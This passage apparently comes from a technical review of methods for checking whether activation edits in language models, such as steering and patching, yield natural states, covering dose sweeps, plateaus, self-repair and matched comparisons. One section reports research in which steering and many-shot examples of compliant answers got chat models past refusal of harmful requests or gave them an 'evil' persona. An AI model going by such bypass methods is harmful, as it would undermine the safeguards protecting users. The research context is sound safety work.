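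Two edits of equal length can therefore change the output by very different amounts. Rescaling edits by natural variation doesn't solve this. Suppose half the directions in a high-dimensional space have a natural variance of 100 and the other half a variance of 1. An isotropic edit of length 5 then has a Mahalanobis length of about 3.6, while an edit of the same length that follows the natural covariance has one of about 0.7. The isotropic edit is more unusual, yet in GPT-2 small this kind of edit changed the output less. A random baseline that is fair for comparing distance from natural states may therefore not be fair for comparing changes in output, or vice versa.

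KL and distance from the original activation are even less closely linked in end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to keep KL low instead of keeping the reconstruction close to the original. Lee and Heimersheim scaled the errors of such SAEs to various lengths and found that KL stayed low up to a length of about 50, then rose steeply. Two natural activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average. Low KL at a large distance could mean that the error lies in the behavioural null-space, or that the reconstruction reaches the same output by a different route. One version of these SAEs reduces the risk of a different route by also penalising errors in later layers. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) measured distances at the last layer, partly because KL curves can hide detail.

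Both equal-distance comparisons used GPT-2 small. Engels and colleagues examined the errors of newer SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. A linear function of the original activation predicted between 15 and 72 per cent of the variance in the error vector, and between 70 and 95 per cent of the variance in its squared length. The part of the error that a linear function couldn't predict raised the loss roughly in proportion to its size, so it was not especially harmful for its size. Isotropic noise is therefore a poor model of SAE error, but these results don't establish whether the newer SAEs disturb the output more than realistic random edits of the same length.

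Even a reconstruction with low KL may use the wrong directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained SAEs with versions whose directions started at random and could change only slightly during training. The nearly random versions closely matched ordinary ReLU SAEs on loss and KL, and sometimes did better.

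## Dose-response curves and the reaction of later layers

A single measurement of loss or entropy describes the output at only one edit strength. In a dose sweep, the researcher repeats the edit at many strengths and plots how the output, or a later layer's activations, change. The curve can show whether an effect appears at strengths the unedited model reaches or only well beyond them. Sweeps also show how later layers react around natural and artificial states. These reactions can differ even when the usual distance measures give the same values for both kinds of state.

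### Running a dose sweep

In the steering formula $h_b + \alpha v$, the number $\alpha$ means little by itself, because doubling the length of $v$ has the same effect as doubling $\alpha$. The natural difference gives it a unit. For a direction $u$ of length one and a set of matched base and source runs, this difference is

$$\Delta = \text{average of } (u \cdot h_s - u \cdot h_b)$$

and an edit of dose $k$ is

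$$\tilde h = h_b + k\,\Delta\,u$$

If the base sentences are singular and the source sentences plural, a dose of 1 moves the state along $u$ by the average difference between the two groups. A subspace patch along $u$ has an average dose of 1, but steering can use any dose. The researcher marks on the plot the range of $u \cdot x$ that covers, say, 95 per cent of held-out natural states $x$. An edited state outside this range is unusual along $u$.

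The invented number coordinate $x_1$ is either −1 or +1, so its natural values differ by 2. Suppose the hidden neuron from that example adds its output, $\max(0, x_1 - 2)$, to the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". Suppose also that a natural route adds $2x_1$ to this logit difference, but its contribution levels off at −2 and 2. The table shows a sweep that starts from a singular sentence.

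| Dose | $x_1$ | Natural route | Hidden neuron | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 8 | 15 | 2 | 13 | 15 |

Grant and colleagues noted that some published experiments use 15-fold scaling. Here, that would turn the plural value of 1 into 15, the state in the last row, where the hidden neuron supplies 13 of the 15 points. A test at that strength alone would show a strong preference for "are" but not its source. The full sweep shows a second rise that begins outside the natural range. Some function vectors also work only far above the natural scale.

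An edit can also have an effect because of its length, whatever its direction. Researchers test for this by repeating the sweep with other directions at the same length. Isotropic random vectors are the simplest control, but they ignore the natural covariance of activations. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, therefore include a random-difference control, which is the average of 30 differences between randomly paired activations. It resembles a steering vector in everything except having a shared concept. They also test principal components. If a concept's direction has a much larger effect than these controls, length alone cannot explain the effect. But a hidden pathway could be just as specific to one direction.

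Length has a side effect of its own, because transformers rescale the residual stream before each attention and MLP block reads it. If $v$ is perpendicular to an activation and three times as long, adding $v$ leaves the original activation with only 32 per cent of its former size after rescaling. The edit has then weakened everything else in the state. To separate direction from length, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotate the activation towards a direction $d$ while keeping its norm constant:

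$$\tilde h(\theta) = \cos\theta\; h_b + \sin\theta\; \|h_b\|\, \frac{d_\perp}{\|d_\perp\|}$$

Here $d_\perp$ is the part of $d$ perpendicular to $h_b$. The rotation still shrinks the original component, which keeps 87 per cent of its length at 30 degrees and disappears at 90. Running both an additive and a rotated sweep shows whether a result depends on how the edit affects length.

### Shapes of curve and their possible causes

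Each common shape has at least one explanation that supports the intended interpretation and one that undermines it.

| Curve | If the interpretation is right | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | Later layers do not use the direction | Later layers correct the change, another component compensates, or the dose is too small |
| Linear | The model uses a graded variable | A dormant direction feeds straight into the output |
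| Step | The model switches between two natural categories | A hidden unit reaches its threshold |
| Saturating | The variable has reached its full natural effect | Rescaling caps the effect, or the output measure has a ceiling |
| Reversing | The variable has a cyclic order, such as days of the week | The edit has begun to break the computation |

Keeping the dose within the natural range does not rule out the alternatives. In the cancelling-weights example, for instance, sweeping $h_2$ gives a straight line even though every coordinate stays within its natural range.

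In the ReLU network from Grant and colleagues, the same edit produces dose-response curves with two different shapes. When the researcher adds $k\delta$ to state B1, the score stays at 0 until $k = 2/3$ and then follows $1.5k - 1$ up to a dose of 1. For B2, the score rises linearly as $0.25k$ over the same range. The score for B1 starts to rise when the hidden unit begins to fire, at two-thirds of the natural dose. By then, the fourth coordinate is already outside its natural range.

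Attribution patching uses only the slope at dose 0, so it is unreliable when the curve bends. Zhang and Wang show that the main part of its error is $\tfrac12 \delta^\top H \delta$, where $\delta$ is now the full change the patch makes and $H$ is the curvature of the output measure. They compare this term with the estimate itself:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|\nabla m \cdot \delta|}$$

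A value near 0 suggests the slope gives a good estimate, while a value near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. The curvature comes mostly from the later layers. Across three model families, it was 2 to 66 times that of the patched neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04).

The slope and curvature at dose 0 can both miss a rise that comes at higher doses. At B1, both are 0, so the estimate and its correction predict no effect, although a full dose raises the score by 0.5. Zhang and Wang also describe a version that splits the patch into several steps and recalculates the slope at each. With four steps, it would give 0.375 here. Their error bounds assume smooth functions and so do not cover this ReLU network, but dose-response curves in trained language models are often similarly flat near dose 0.

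### Activation plateaus in language models

In 2024, Heimersheim and Mendel reported that small changes to an early activation in GPT-2 barely altered the activations in its last layer, while slightly larger changes altered them abruptly. The flat region around the natural activation is called an activation plateau. They found plateaus around activations from real text but not around random samples with the same overall statistics.

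Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, extended this to OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They replaced the last token's activation after the first layer with each of 50 points on the straight line between two natural activations $A$ and $B$, and measured how far the last layer's activation moved from its unedited value.

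When the two prompts called for different continuations, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the curve was flat, jumped, and was flat again. For prompts ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it was nearly straight. Janiak and colleagues conclude that dissimilar prompts occupy separate stable regions, while similar ones probably share a region. These examples come from only three pairs of each kind in the smallest Qwen2 model, and the contrast was weaker in larger ones. Each curve is also divided by its own final value, so a straight line does not show how large the total change was.

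In 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts, the median curve was nearly straight in untrained models and became steeper with training and with model size. Models therefore learn plateaus. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families but named Gemma as an exception. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later measured plateaus in Gemma 2.

Researchers can also use plateaus to test artificial states. Giglemiani and colleagues built activations for GPT-2 small from SAE directions. A baseline version replaced each active direction with another that was active about as often. A structured version also matched the angles between directions. The researchers then ran two sweeps of 100 steps, each of length 0.5.

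The first sweep started at a natural activation and moved towards each kind of state. The table shows the average step at which the last layer changed fastest.

| Target of the sweep | Step of fastest change | Difference from natural targets (0 = same distribution) |
|---|---|---|
| Another natural activation | 41.1 | 0 |
| Structured SAE combination | 43.5 | 0.11 |
| Baseline SAE combination | 49.6 | 0.28 |
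| Gaussian sample with natural mean and covariance | 52.5 | 0.45 |

Natural activations were about 40 apart on average, so the jump came roughly halfway to a natural target. The structured combinations look almost natural on this test. Part of their advantage over the baseline comes from lying closer to the starting state, because the gap between the combinations and the baseline narrowed when Giglemiani and colleagues scaled the steps to each distance.

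The second sweep started at each kind of state and moved towards a random one. Plateaus were flatter around natural activations than around either kind of SAE combination, and reconstruction error contributed little to the difference. A state can therefore resemble a natural one when it is the target of an edit but still have a less flat plateau around it. The first sweep alone would not have shown this.

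### Error correction along feature directions

One theory is that plateaus result from error correction. Models may represent more features than they have dimensions (superposition). The features' directions must then overlap, so each active feature creates small false signals along the others. To compute with these features, later layers would have to suppress the false signals and keep the real ones. The theory predicts that a change of a given size has more effect when it is all along one feature's direction than when it is split between two.

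Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested the prediction by rotating activations at layer 2 and measuring the change at the second-to-last layer. They used 30 short text samples and took the median response. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which this response exceeds a threshold, set for each pair of directions at half the smaller of their two maximum responses. If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the angles for two directions on their own, and $\theta$ is the angle for a mixture with proportions $\cos\varphi$ and $\sin\varphi$, they fit

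$$\left(\frac{\sin\theta\cos\varphi}{\sin\theta_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{\sin\theta\sin\varphi}{\sin\theta_2}\right)^p = 1$$

With $p = 2$, mixtures leave the plateau as easily as pure directions, after adjusting for how sensitive the model is to each. If $p$ is higher, mixtures have to go further than pure directions to leave it.

| Directions in Gemma 2 9B | Mean $p$ | 95% confidence interval |
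|---|---|---|
| Differences between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 |
| Frequently active SAE directions | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 |
| Directions optimised to change a later layer | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 |
| Random-difference control | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 |
| Isotropic random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 |

The result for matched prompts also held in five other models, at other layers, with additive edits, and with KL divergence as the response. Rotating the directions towards random ones steadily lowered the exponent from about 2.4 to 2. The random-difference control matters most here because it rules out natural covariance as the cause.

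The effect is nevertheless small. Under the formula, if two directions have the same plateau-breaking angle, an equal mixture must be $2^{1/2 - 1/p}$ times as long as either direction alone to break the plateau. For $p = 2.4$, this is 6 per cent longer, compared with 41 per cent if each direction had its own independent threshold. Imperfect directions may make the effect look smaller than it is. In a small network with known features, $p$ was 3 to 3.4 along the true directions but 2.3 to 2.6 along directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to them.

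Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that plateaus may reflect some other learned robustness, or a process that returns states to a curved natural set. They also report, from preliminary work, that searching for directions with a high $p$ finds some that do not otherwise behave like features. A high exponent is therefore evidence that the model treats a direction differently from mixtures, but it does not identify the variable. Whatever their cause, plateaus make a flat curve weaker evidence that the model ignores a direction, because a small edit can have no effect even along a direction the model uses.

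### Self-repair after ablation

Later layers can also compensate for a missing component, as the backup heads do in the indirect-object task. This is called self-repair. Suppose an attention head adds 2 to the logit difference, and a later head adds 1.5 more than usual when a researcher ablates the first. The ablation then lowers the logit difference by only 0.5, a quarter of the first head's contribution in the unedited run.

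Some compensation occurs without a backup component, through the final rescaling alone. Suppose the final residual stream has length 50, and one component contributes a part of length 20 that is perpendicular to the rest. Removing it reduces the length to 45.8, so the final rescaling enlarges everything else by 9 per cent. If the component adds 2 to the logit difference and everything else adds 5, ablation lowers the total from 7 to 5.46, and the measured effect is 1.54 instead of 2.

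Self-repair, in which other components compensate for an ablated one, can make an important component look unimportant. The effects of separate ablations may then add up to much less than the effect of removing the components together. Self-repair can also distort a dose sweep by keeping the curve flat until the other components can no longer compensate, when it becomes steep. This looks the same as a plateau.

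A researcher can measure the head's direct contribution by holding every later component at its value from the base run. In the first example, this restores the effect to 2. But holding them fixed combines an ablated head with later components that behave as if the head were intact, and this combination may not occur on any input. The direct and total effects measure different things, so reporting both is more informative than reporting either alone. Replacing the head's output with its value on a similar sentence may cause less self-repair than ablating the head, if the backup responds to a missing signal but not to a different one.

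### Norm growth around natural activations

*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, an October 2026 paper by Finlayson and colleagues, looks for error correction in the way layers stretch and compress the space around an activation. For a natural activation $x$ and a perpendicular direction $u$ of length one, they pass every point on a circle through a block of layers $f$:

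$$\gamma(\theta) = \|x\|\left(\cos\theta\, \frac{x}{\|x\|} + \sin\theta\, u\right)$$

This is the same constant-norm rotation, continued through a full circle. Straight lines extend to activations with very large norms, where the layers add an almost constant vector, so the far ends of a line show little about the region where natural states lie. The circle avoids this problem by keeping the norm fixed.

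The two measurements along the circle are norm growth and speed. Norm growth is $\|f(\gamma(\theta))\| / \|\gamma(\theta)\|$, the factor by which the layers lengthen the state. Speed is how quickly $f(\gamma(\theta))$ moves as $\theta$ changes, so a low speed means the layers bring neighbouring states closer together.

The experiments covered Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3 8B Instruct, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. In most intermediate layers, natural activations lay in what Finlayson and colleagues call a basin, a region of modest norm growth surrounded by higher growth. They often sat on a small peak in norm growth within the basin. Gaussian samples with the same mean and covariance also fell inside the basin but not on the peak, and many layers reduced their norm. A threshold on norm growth was often enough to distinguish natural activations from the Gaussian samples.

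| Model | Norm growth, best layer | Norm growth, worst layer | Barrier between pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.983 | 0.555 | 0.963 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.997 | 0.618 | 0.984 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.965 | 0.478 | 0.938 |

The numbers are AUROCs for distinguishing natural activations from Gaussian ones (0.5 is chance). The first two columns cover the layers the paper lists. The best layer differs between models and some layers are useless, so a researcher has to choose the layer on one sample and test it on another.

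The last column comes from measurements along circles through two activations. Between two natural activations, speed rose to a peak, so the layers pushed apart the states on either side of it. Pairs of Gaussian samples typically had no such peak between them and shared one basin. This difference appeared only across several layers together, and speed at a single activation did not distinguish natural states from artificial ones.

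Later layers respond differently to natural activations than to Gaussian imitations with the same mean and covariance, so they must respond to some structure beyond those two statistics. Some distance scores cannot detect this difference. Apart from sampling error, the Fréchet distance between the two sets is zero, and their average squared Mahalanobis distances are equal.

The evidence is less direct for checking edits. Finlayson and colleagues tested wholly artificial activations, whereas a subspace patch leaves most of a natural activation intact. A hidden pathway of a few neurons might hardly affect the norm. A natural state copied into the wrong sentence would probably show normal norm growth too, because the measurement covers one position and some of the experiments removed the context. Unusual norm growth is a good reason to doubt an edited state, but normal growth is only limited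 evidence that the edit is valid.

Artificial states also became more natural as they passed through later layers, with their norm growth approaching that of real activations. An edit can therefore create an unnatural state and still lead to an ordinary output. Measuring norm growth just after the edit is more likely to reveal the unnatural state, because fewer layers have altered it.

#### Steering between language basins

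If natural states lie in separate basins, steering may work by moving a state from one basin to another. Finlayson and colleagues tested this by steering Llama 3.1 from English to Chinese at layer 16, along the difference between the two languages' average activations. Their adaptive method sets the steering strength separately for each token, so the state lands where speed is lowest in the neighbouring basin. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 tokens for which the most probable next token was Chinese.

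| Steering strength | Wikipedia | Other web text |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, full difference of averages | 59.23 | 58.61 |
| Fixed, tuned on 1,000 activations | 68.07 | 74.81 |
| Adaptive | 69.10 | 77.94 |
| Best strength for each token, chosen by looking at the output | 79.13 | 82.36 |

The adaptive method beat the tuned fixed strength by about 1 percentage point on Wikipedia and 3 on other text, without using any Chinese output to set the strength. This supports the idea that basins matter for behaviour, but the method was compared only with fixed strengths. Another rule that adapts to each token, such as moving every state to the Chinese average along the steering direction, might do equally well without relying on basins.

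### Steering along a curve of natural states

Steering in a straight line from one day of the week to another passes through the space inside the curve of natural states. If the activations for the seven days lay evenly on a circle, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday would be 22 per cent of the radius from the centre.

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, by Wurgaft and colleagues (May 2026), compares straight paths with paths along a fitted curve. The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B on simple addition questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages. Wurgaft and colleagues proceeded as follows:

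1. Reduce the activations at layer 28 to 64 principal components and average those that share an answer.
2. Fit a smooth curve through these averages, closed for weekdays and months and open for letters and ages.
3. Fit a second curve through the average output probabilities for each answer.
4. For each pair of answers, insert 50 points from the activation curve, and 50 from the straight line, into runs on 16 prompts.

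Along the curve, probability moved smoothly through the intermediate answers, for example from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday, without the jumps that occurred along straight lines.

To measure how natural the outputs were, Wurgaft and colleagues used an energy: the distance between each output and the nearest point on the output curve, accumulated over the path. For two sets of probabilities $p$ and $q$, the distance is

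$$d(p, q) = -\log \sum_i \sqrt{p_i q_i}$$

which is 0 when they are identical. They also tested whether distances between answers in activation space matched distances along the output curve.

| Task | Correlation, along the activation curve | Correlation, straight line | Energy, along the curve | Energy, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
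| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, following the curve lowered the energy by a factor of 2.8. A reverse test, in which Wurgaft and colleagues searched for activations that would produce outputs along the output curve, gave similar results. The paths they found followed the activation curve better than a straight line did. For weekdays, the fit ($R^2$) was 0.77 for these paths and 0.42 for the straight line. For ages, it was 0.47 and 0.24.

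The energy compares outputs with a fitted curve, which for weekdays passes through only seven averages. Between those averages, the curve is a guess about what the model might output, so a low energy there does not show that any real prompt produces such outputs. The transition plots also average over 16 prompts. If the output for each prompt switched abruptly from Monday to Tuesday at a slightly different point, the average would still look smooth.

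#### Learning the geometry from data

The fitted curve requires labels for the answers and a decision about their order. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, a follow-up from the same month, replaced both with an encoder, a network trained so that distances between its outputs match differences between the language model's answer probabilities. The path between two activations is then the shortest one as the encoder measures length. Individual prompts need no labels, although the researcher still has to list the possible answers. The follow-up used the same four tasks and reported these energies:

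| Task | Straight line | Labelled curve | Learned path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.1014 | 0.1011 | 0.0085 |
| Months | 0.1116 | 0.1152 | 0.0456 |
| Letters | 0.0261 | 0.0232 | 0.0352 |
| Ages | 0.1882 | 0.2076 | 0.5308 |

The learned path was more natural for weekdays and months but less natural for letters and ages. The labelled curve clearly outperformed the straight line in the original study, but in the follow-up it was barely better for weekdays and worse for months and ages. The follow-up used the instruction-tuned model, which may explain part of the difference.

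The comparison between methods is also uneven. The straight line and the labelled curve changed only the 64 principal components and kept the rest of the prompt's own activation, while the learned path replaced all 4,096 dimensions. For weekdays, the first two made the target day the most probable token in 29 per cent of pairs, against 76 per cent for the learned path. An edit that barely changes the output can have low energy on some tasks because it stays near the starting answer. Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and suggest running the straight line and the labelled curve in all 4,096 dimensions. Without that control, the improvement for weekdays and months could come from replacing more of the activation rather than from taking a better path.

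They also calculated the weekday paths using the exact sensitivity of the model's outputs instead of the encoder. The two sets differed by only 0.2 per cent of the distance between their endpoints. That could mean that the encoder is accurate, or that the optimiser left both sets close to a shared starting path. The same missing control would help to distinguish between these explanations.

### When a smooth transition is evidence of validity

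Plateaus imply that the output changes in sharp steps, while steering along a manifold changes it gradually. Much of this difference comes from whether the model has natural states between the two endpoints. The model produces no ordered series of states between "was very" and "was in", so a path between them leaves one stable region and enters another. Between the ages 36 and 91, it has 54 intermediate ages to represent, and a path that follows them stays near natural states throughout. The nearly straight response curves that Janiak and colleagues found for similar prompts fit this explanation.

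The experiments also edited different layers. Janiak and colleagues edited activations after the first layer, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues edited them at layer 28 of 32, which leaves few later layers to sharpen a difference. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim note that plateaus become more pronounced with more layers between the edit and the measurement, and Janiak and colleagues saw smoother curves when they edited after layer 7 than after layer 1. Some of the smoothness in manifold steering may therefore come from the choice of layer. Repeating the manifold steering experiment at an early layer, with a separate curve for each prompt, would show how much of the smoothness does.

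A smooth transition supports an edit's validity only if the natural states form a continuum. For ages, a researcher can check this by comparing the edited state at each point with activations from questions whose answer is that age. A smooth transition is weaker evidence for weekdays, because a point between Monday and Tuesday is natural only if the model is sometimes undecided between them.

Grammatical number has two main values, and few sentences, such as "The sheep near the senators", fall in between. Two plateaus would produce a sharp switch from "is" to "are", so a sharp switch is not evidence against the edit, and a gradual change is not evidence for it. A more useful test is to add small random changes to the edited state at dose 1, as Giglemiani and colleagues did with SAE combinations. The researcher can then compare the width of the plateau around the edited state with the widths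 of those around activations from natural plural sentences.

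## Comparison with states the model reaches by itself

The plural sentence puts the model in a plural state without any edit. For many edits, a researcher can similarly find an input that gives the model the intended value naturally. The activation the model produces on that input is the matched natural state. Comparing an edited state with its matched state is a stricter test than measuring its distance from a broad sample of activations, because it shows whether the edited state is ordinary for the value it is supposed to carry, not just for its site.

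### Comparing the site, the later layers and the output

The researcher runs the model once with the edit and once on the matched input, then compares the two runs at the edited site, in later layers and at the output. Each comparison needs two reference distances. The first, between the unedited base run and the matched run, is the gap the edit had to close. The second, between two matched runs on different inputs, shows how much natural states with the same value vary.

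The ReLU network from Grant and colleagues shows why the later layers matter. Steering by $\delta$ should turn class-B states into class-A ones, so the matched natural states are A1 and A2. The table gives each state's distance from the nearer of the two, first at the edited site and then in the three units of the next layer.

| State | Distance at the site | Distance in the units | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
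| B1, unedited | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0 |
| B1 + δ | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.5 |
| B2, unedited | 1.41 | 0.25 | 0 |
| B2 + δ | 0.87 | 0 | 0.25 |

At the site, both edits bring the state closer to class A and leave it at the same distance. Both scores also match a natural class-A score. In the next layer, however, B2 + δ coincides with A1, while B1 + δ is further from class A than the unedited B1, because the hidden unit fires. Comparing this distance with the ordinary variation within class A would not have exposed the problem, since A1 and A2 are 0.56 apart in this layer, but comparing it with the unedited run does.

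### Whether an exact match exists

An edited state will almost never exactly match a natural one. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove this for steering in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*. They treat the squared distance between a steered activation and the activation from another prompt as a function of the model's weights. For common smooth activation functions, this distance is real-analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series around every point. Such a function is zero either everywhere or only on a set of measure zero, and finding one setting of the weights where the two activations differ rules out the first case. The probability of a match is then zero for weights that start from an ordinary random distribution and go through a finite number of training steps.

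The result covers both random steering vectors and differences between group averages. A researcher can construct a vector that produces exactly a natural activation at one position, but the activations at the next position will then almost surely differ. An edited state can therefore be natural at its own site but not in combination with the rest of the run.

The theorem applies equally to adding a random vector one-millionth as long as the activation, so it does not distinguish harmless edits from harmful ones. Whether an edit harms an experiment depends on how close the edited state is to the nearest natural state and whether later layers respond to the difference. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of closeness to future work.

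Their experiments measure distances in three chat models with 0.5 to about 1 billion parameters. They steered the models away from refusing harmful requests or towards an "evil" persona, using ten prompts for each. They tried to recover each prompt from the activations with SipIt, an algorithm that tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position and keeps the one that matches before moving to the next position. SipIt recovered the original prompts from natural activations but failed at the first token every time on steered ones. The nearest token to the steered activation was usually still the original one, even at high steering strengths.

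This is weaker evidence than it looks, because SipIt can vary only one token at the first position, and a single token is unlikely to put a model in a state of having decided to comply with a harmful request. A longer prompt might come closer to that state.

Mishra and colleagues placed up to 64 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers before the test request. With 32 or 64 examples, the model often complied. Yet its natural activations were closest to the steered ones with no examples, and moved further away as examples were added. They conclude that steering and prompting with examples get past refusal by different means.

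Besides changing the model's willingness to comply, the 64 examples add topics, formatting and thousands of tokens of context. A distance measured over all dimensions includes all of these changes, so the growing distance could come mostly from the extra text. Two useful controls would be to use the same number of harmless examples and to measure the change along the refusal direction separately.

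Mishra and colleagues have better evidence for their practical claim that success with steering does not imply success with prompts. They tested a version of Llama 3 8B trained to resist attacks on its activations. Steering made it comply with 91 per cent of 572 harmful requests, while forcing its answer to begin with "Here" made it comply with none, though other prompts might have worked.

### Pairs that differ only in the intended value

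Extra differences can also make a good edit look bad. In the invented two-coordinate example, the subspace patch correctly gives (1, 2), but this state is 3 away from the source activation, (1, 5), because the second coordinate differs. The right comparison is with a plural-sentence activation whose second coordinate is also 2.

Minimal pairs, such as "The author near the senators" and "The authors near the senators", come closest to providing this. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, used four related inputs to test whether a change learned from one pair carries over to another. They trained small recurrent networks to copy or reverse sequences of six numbers. Shortened to three numbers, one of their tests is

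$$h(2,1,7) - h(3,1,0) + h(3,5,0) \approx h(2,5,7)$$

where $h$ is the network's encoding of the sequence. The second and third terms form a minimal pair that replaces 1 with 5 in the middle. Adding their difference to the first encoding should give the encoding of the sequence with the same replacement. In 99.2 per cent of tests, the natural encoding with the highest cosine similarity to the result was the correct one. Unlike some earlier tests of this kind, theirs kept the input sequences among the candidates, so an edit that barely moved the state would have failed.

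Even when an edited state is nearer to the right natural state than to any other, the two can still be far apart. Zhang and McCoy also compared how replacing one subject with another changed the encodings of different sentences in ModernBERT, a text-embedding model. The changes pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.89, but two vectors of equal length with this cosine still differ by 47 per cent of their length.

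In another test, they replaced the entire encoding with an approximation built from separate vectors for each number and position. The recurrent networks then gave the correct output 99.97 per cent of the time, although the approximation explained only 94 per cent of the variance in the encodings. The remaining 6 per cent had almost no effect on the outputs, so correct outputs do not establish that an edited state matches the one the network would have produced itself.

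Researchers often average many pairs to remove accidental differences, but this works only for differences that vary in direction from pair to pair. If the plural sentences in a sample are usually longer, the average difference includes length as well as grammatical number, and a larger sample will not remove the effect of length. An average of natural states may also be unnatural itself, so it is better to compare an edited state with individual matched states.

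The choice of where to read activations can also introduce differences. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) sorts published steering methods by whether they use the prompt alone, the prompt with an answer that shows the target behaviour, or the answer alone. Some methods read the last token, while others average over the whole sequence. A vector from the last token of a prompt may reflect what the model is about to do, whereas an average over an answer also reflects the words already written. Matched states should come from the same position and kind of text as the edit.

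### Prompts as a natural reference for steering

A prompt that asks for a behaviour offers another way to obtain matched states. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, compare activations on the same answer under two prompts. They first generate an answer $y$ from a prompt $x'$ that requests a trait such as sycophancy, then feed the same answer to the model after the original prompt $x$. At answer token $i$, the natural change is

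$$\Delta_i = h_i(x', y) - h_i(x, y)$$

Both runs contain the same answer, so different wording at the measured positions cannot cause the change. Heyman and Vandeputte found that in Llama 3.2 3B the change was strong at some token positions and almost absent at others. They report the same pattern for other traits and models. Ordinary steering adds the same vector at every position, so it cannot reproduce this pattern.

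The same is true of methods that adjust the strength at each token so that every token has the same amount of the steering direction afterward. Heyman and Vandeputte include Vogels and colleagues' in-distribution steering among these methods. So a method can keep every state within a natural range and still distribute the change across tokens in a way that no prompt does.

Heyman and Vandeputte instead train a strength for each token, calculated from the activation itself:

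$$\tilde h_i = h_i + \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot h_i + b)\,v$$

Training adjusts $w$, $b$ and the direction $v$ to minimise the squared distance from the prompted activations at the edited layer and every later one. Including the later layers discourages edits that match the prompted activations at the edited layer but diverge from them afterwards. On three benchmarks, the resulting models outperformed existing steering methods, especially when the comparison required coherent text.

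An alternative objective trained the edit only to raise the probability of the prompted answer. It could work better for traits that a single direction describes poorly, even though it did not keep the intermediate activations close to the prompted ones. The edit that controls the model best can therefore differ from the one that most closely matches its natural states.

The reference is not fully natural, because the base run contains a sycophantic answer to a prompt that did not ask for one. The model may infer the trait from the answer's opening words, which could make $\Delta_i$ small at later tokens, where the text already conveys what the prompt would have added. $\Delta_i$ also includes any information about the prompt that is unrelated to the trait, such as the presence of an instruction.

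### Human-written and generated counterfactual texts

Many concepts have no minimal pair that changes only one word. Turning a restaurant review's praise of the food into criticism, with everything else unchanged, may take several edits. For *CEBaB* (Abraham and D'Oosterlinck, 2022), annotators edited reviews in this way to change one of four aspects: food, service, noise or ambiance. According to *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022), the dataset grew from 2,299 original reviews to 15,089 texts, and five people rated the sentiment of each text.

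For an original text $x$ and its rewritten version $x'$, the benchmark estimates the concept's effect on a model's output $f$ as

$$\text{effect} = f(x') - f(x)$$

An activation edit should have the same effect on the output as changing the input from $x$ to $x'$. Both effects are measured from $f(x)$, so the edited output can be compared directly with $f(x')$. *CEBaB* was built to evaluate explanations of model behaviour, but researchers have also used it to evaluate edits. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) appends a prompt to each review so that a language model predicts a positive or negative adjective for one aspect. The paper learns a subspace for that aspect from the prompt's last hidden state, then uses *CEBaB* to test an intervention on the subspace.

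Without rewritten texts, a researcher can look for a different real review with the desired combination of ratings, as *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* also does. This review is natural, but it differs from the original in dish, length, style and everything else the ratings don't cover, and these differences would dominate any comparison of individual activations. Rewritten reviews keep most of the original text, although an annotator who changes the verdict on the food may also change the tone.

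Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, describe human-written counterfactuals as an imperfect proxy because no one knows what the same author would have written if the concept had been different. They generate texts from an explicit causal model instead:

1. Specify which concepts influence which others, and draw random values for everything the graph leaves open, including a text template and an author persona.
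2. Calculate the concepts and have a language model write the text.
3. Change one concept, keep all the random values fixed, and recalculate the concepts that depend on it.
4. Have the language model write the new text with randomness in its word choice switched off.

The second text keeps the first text's random values, so it is a true counterfactual for this generating process. Toker and colleagues built datasets for disease detection, CV screening and the prediction of workplace violence. They call the counterfactuals "silver" rather than "gold" because the process and the texts are synthetic. The language model may also reword sentences unrelated to the changed concept, and those differences would appear in the activations.

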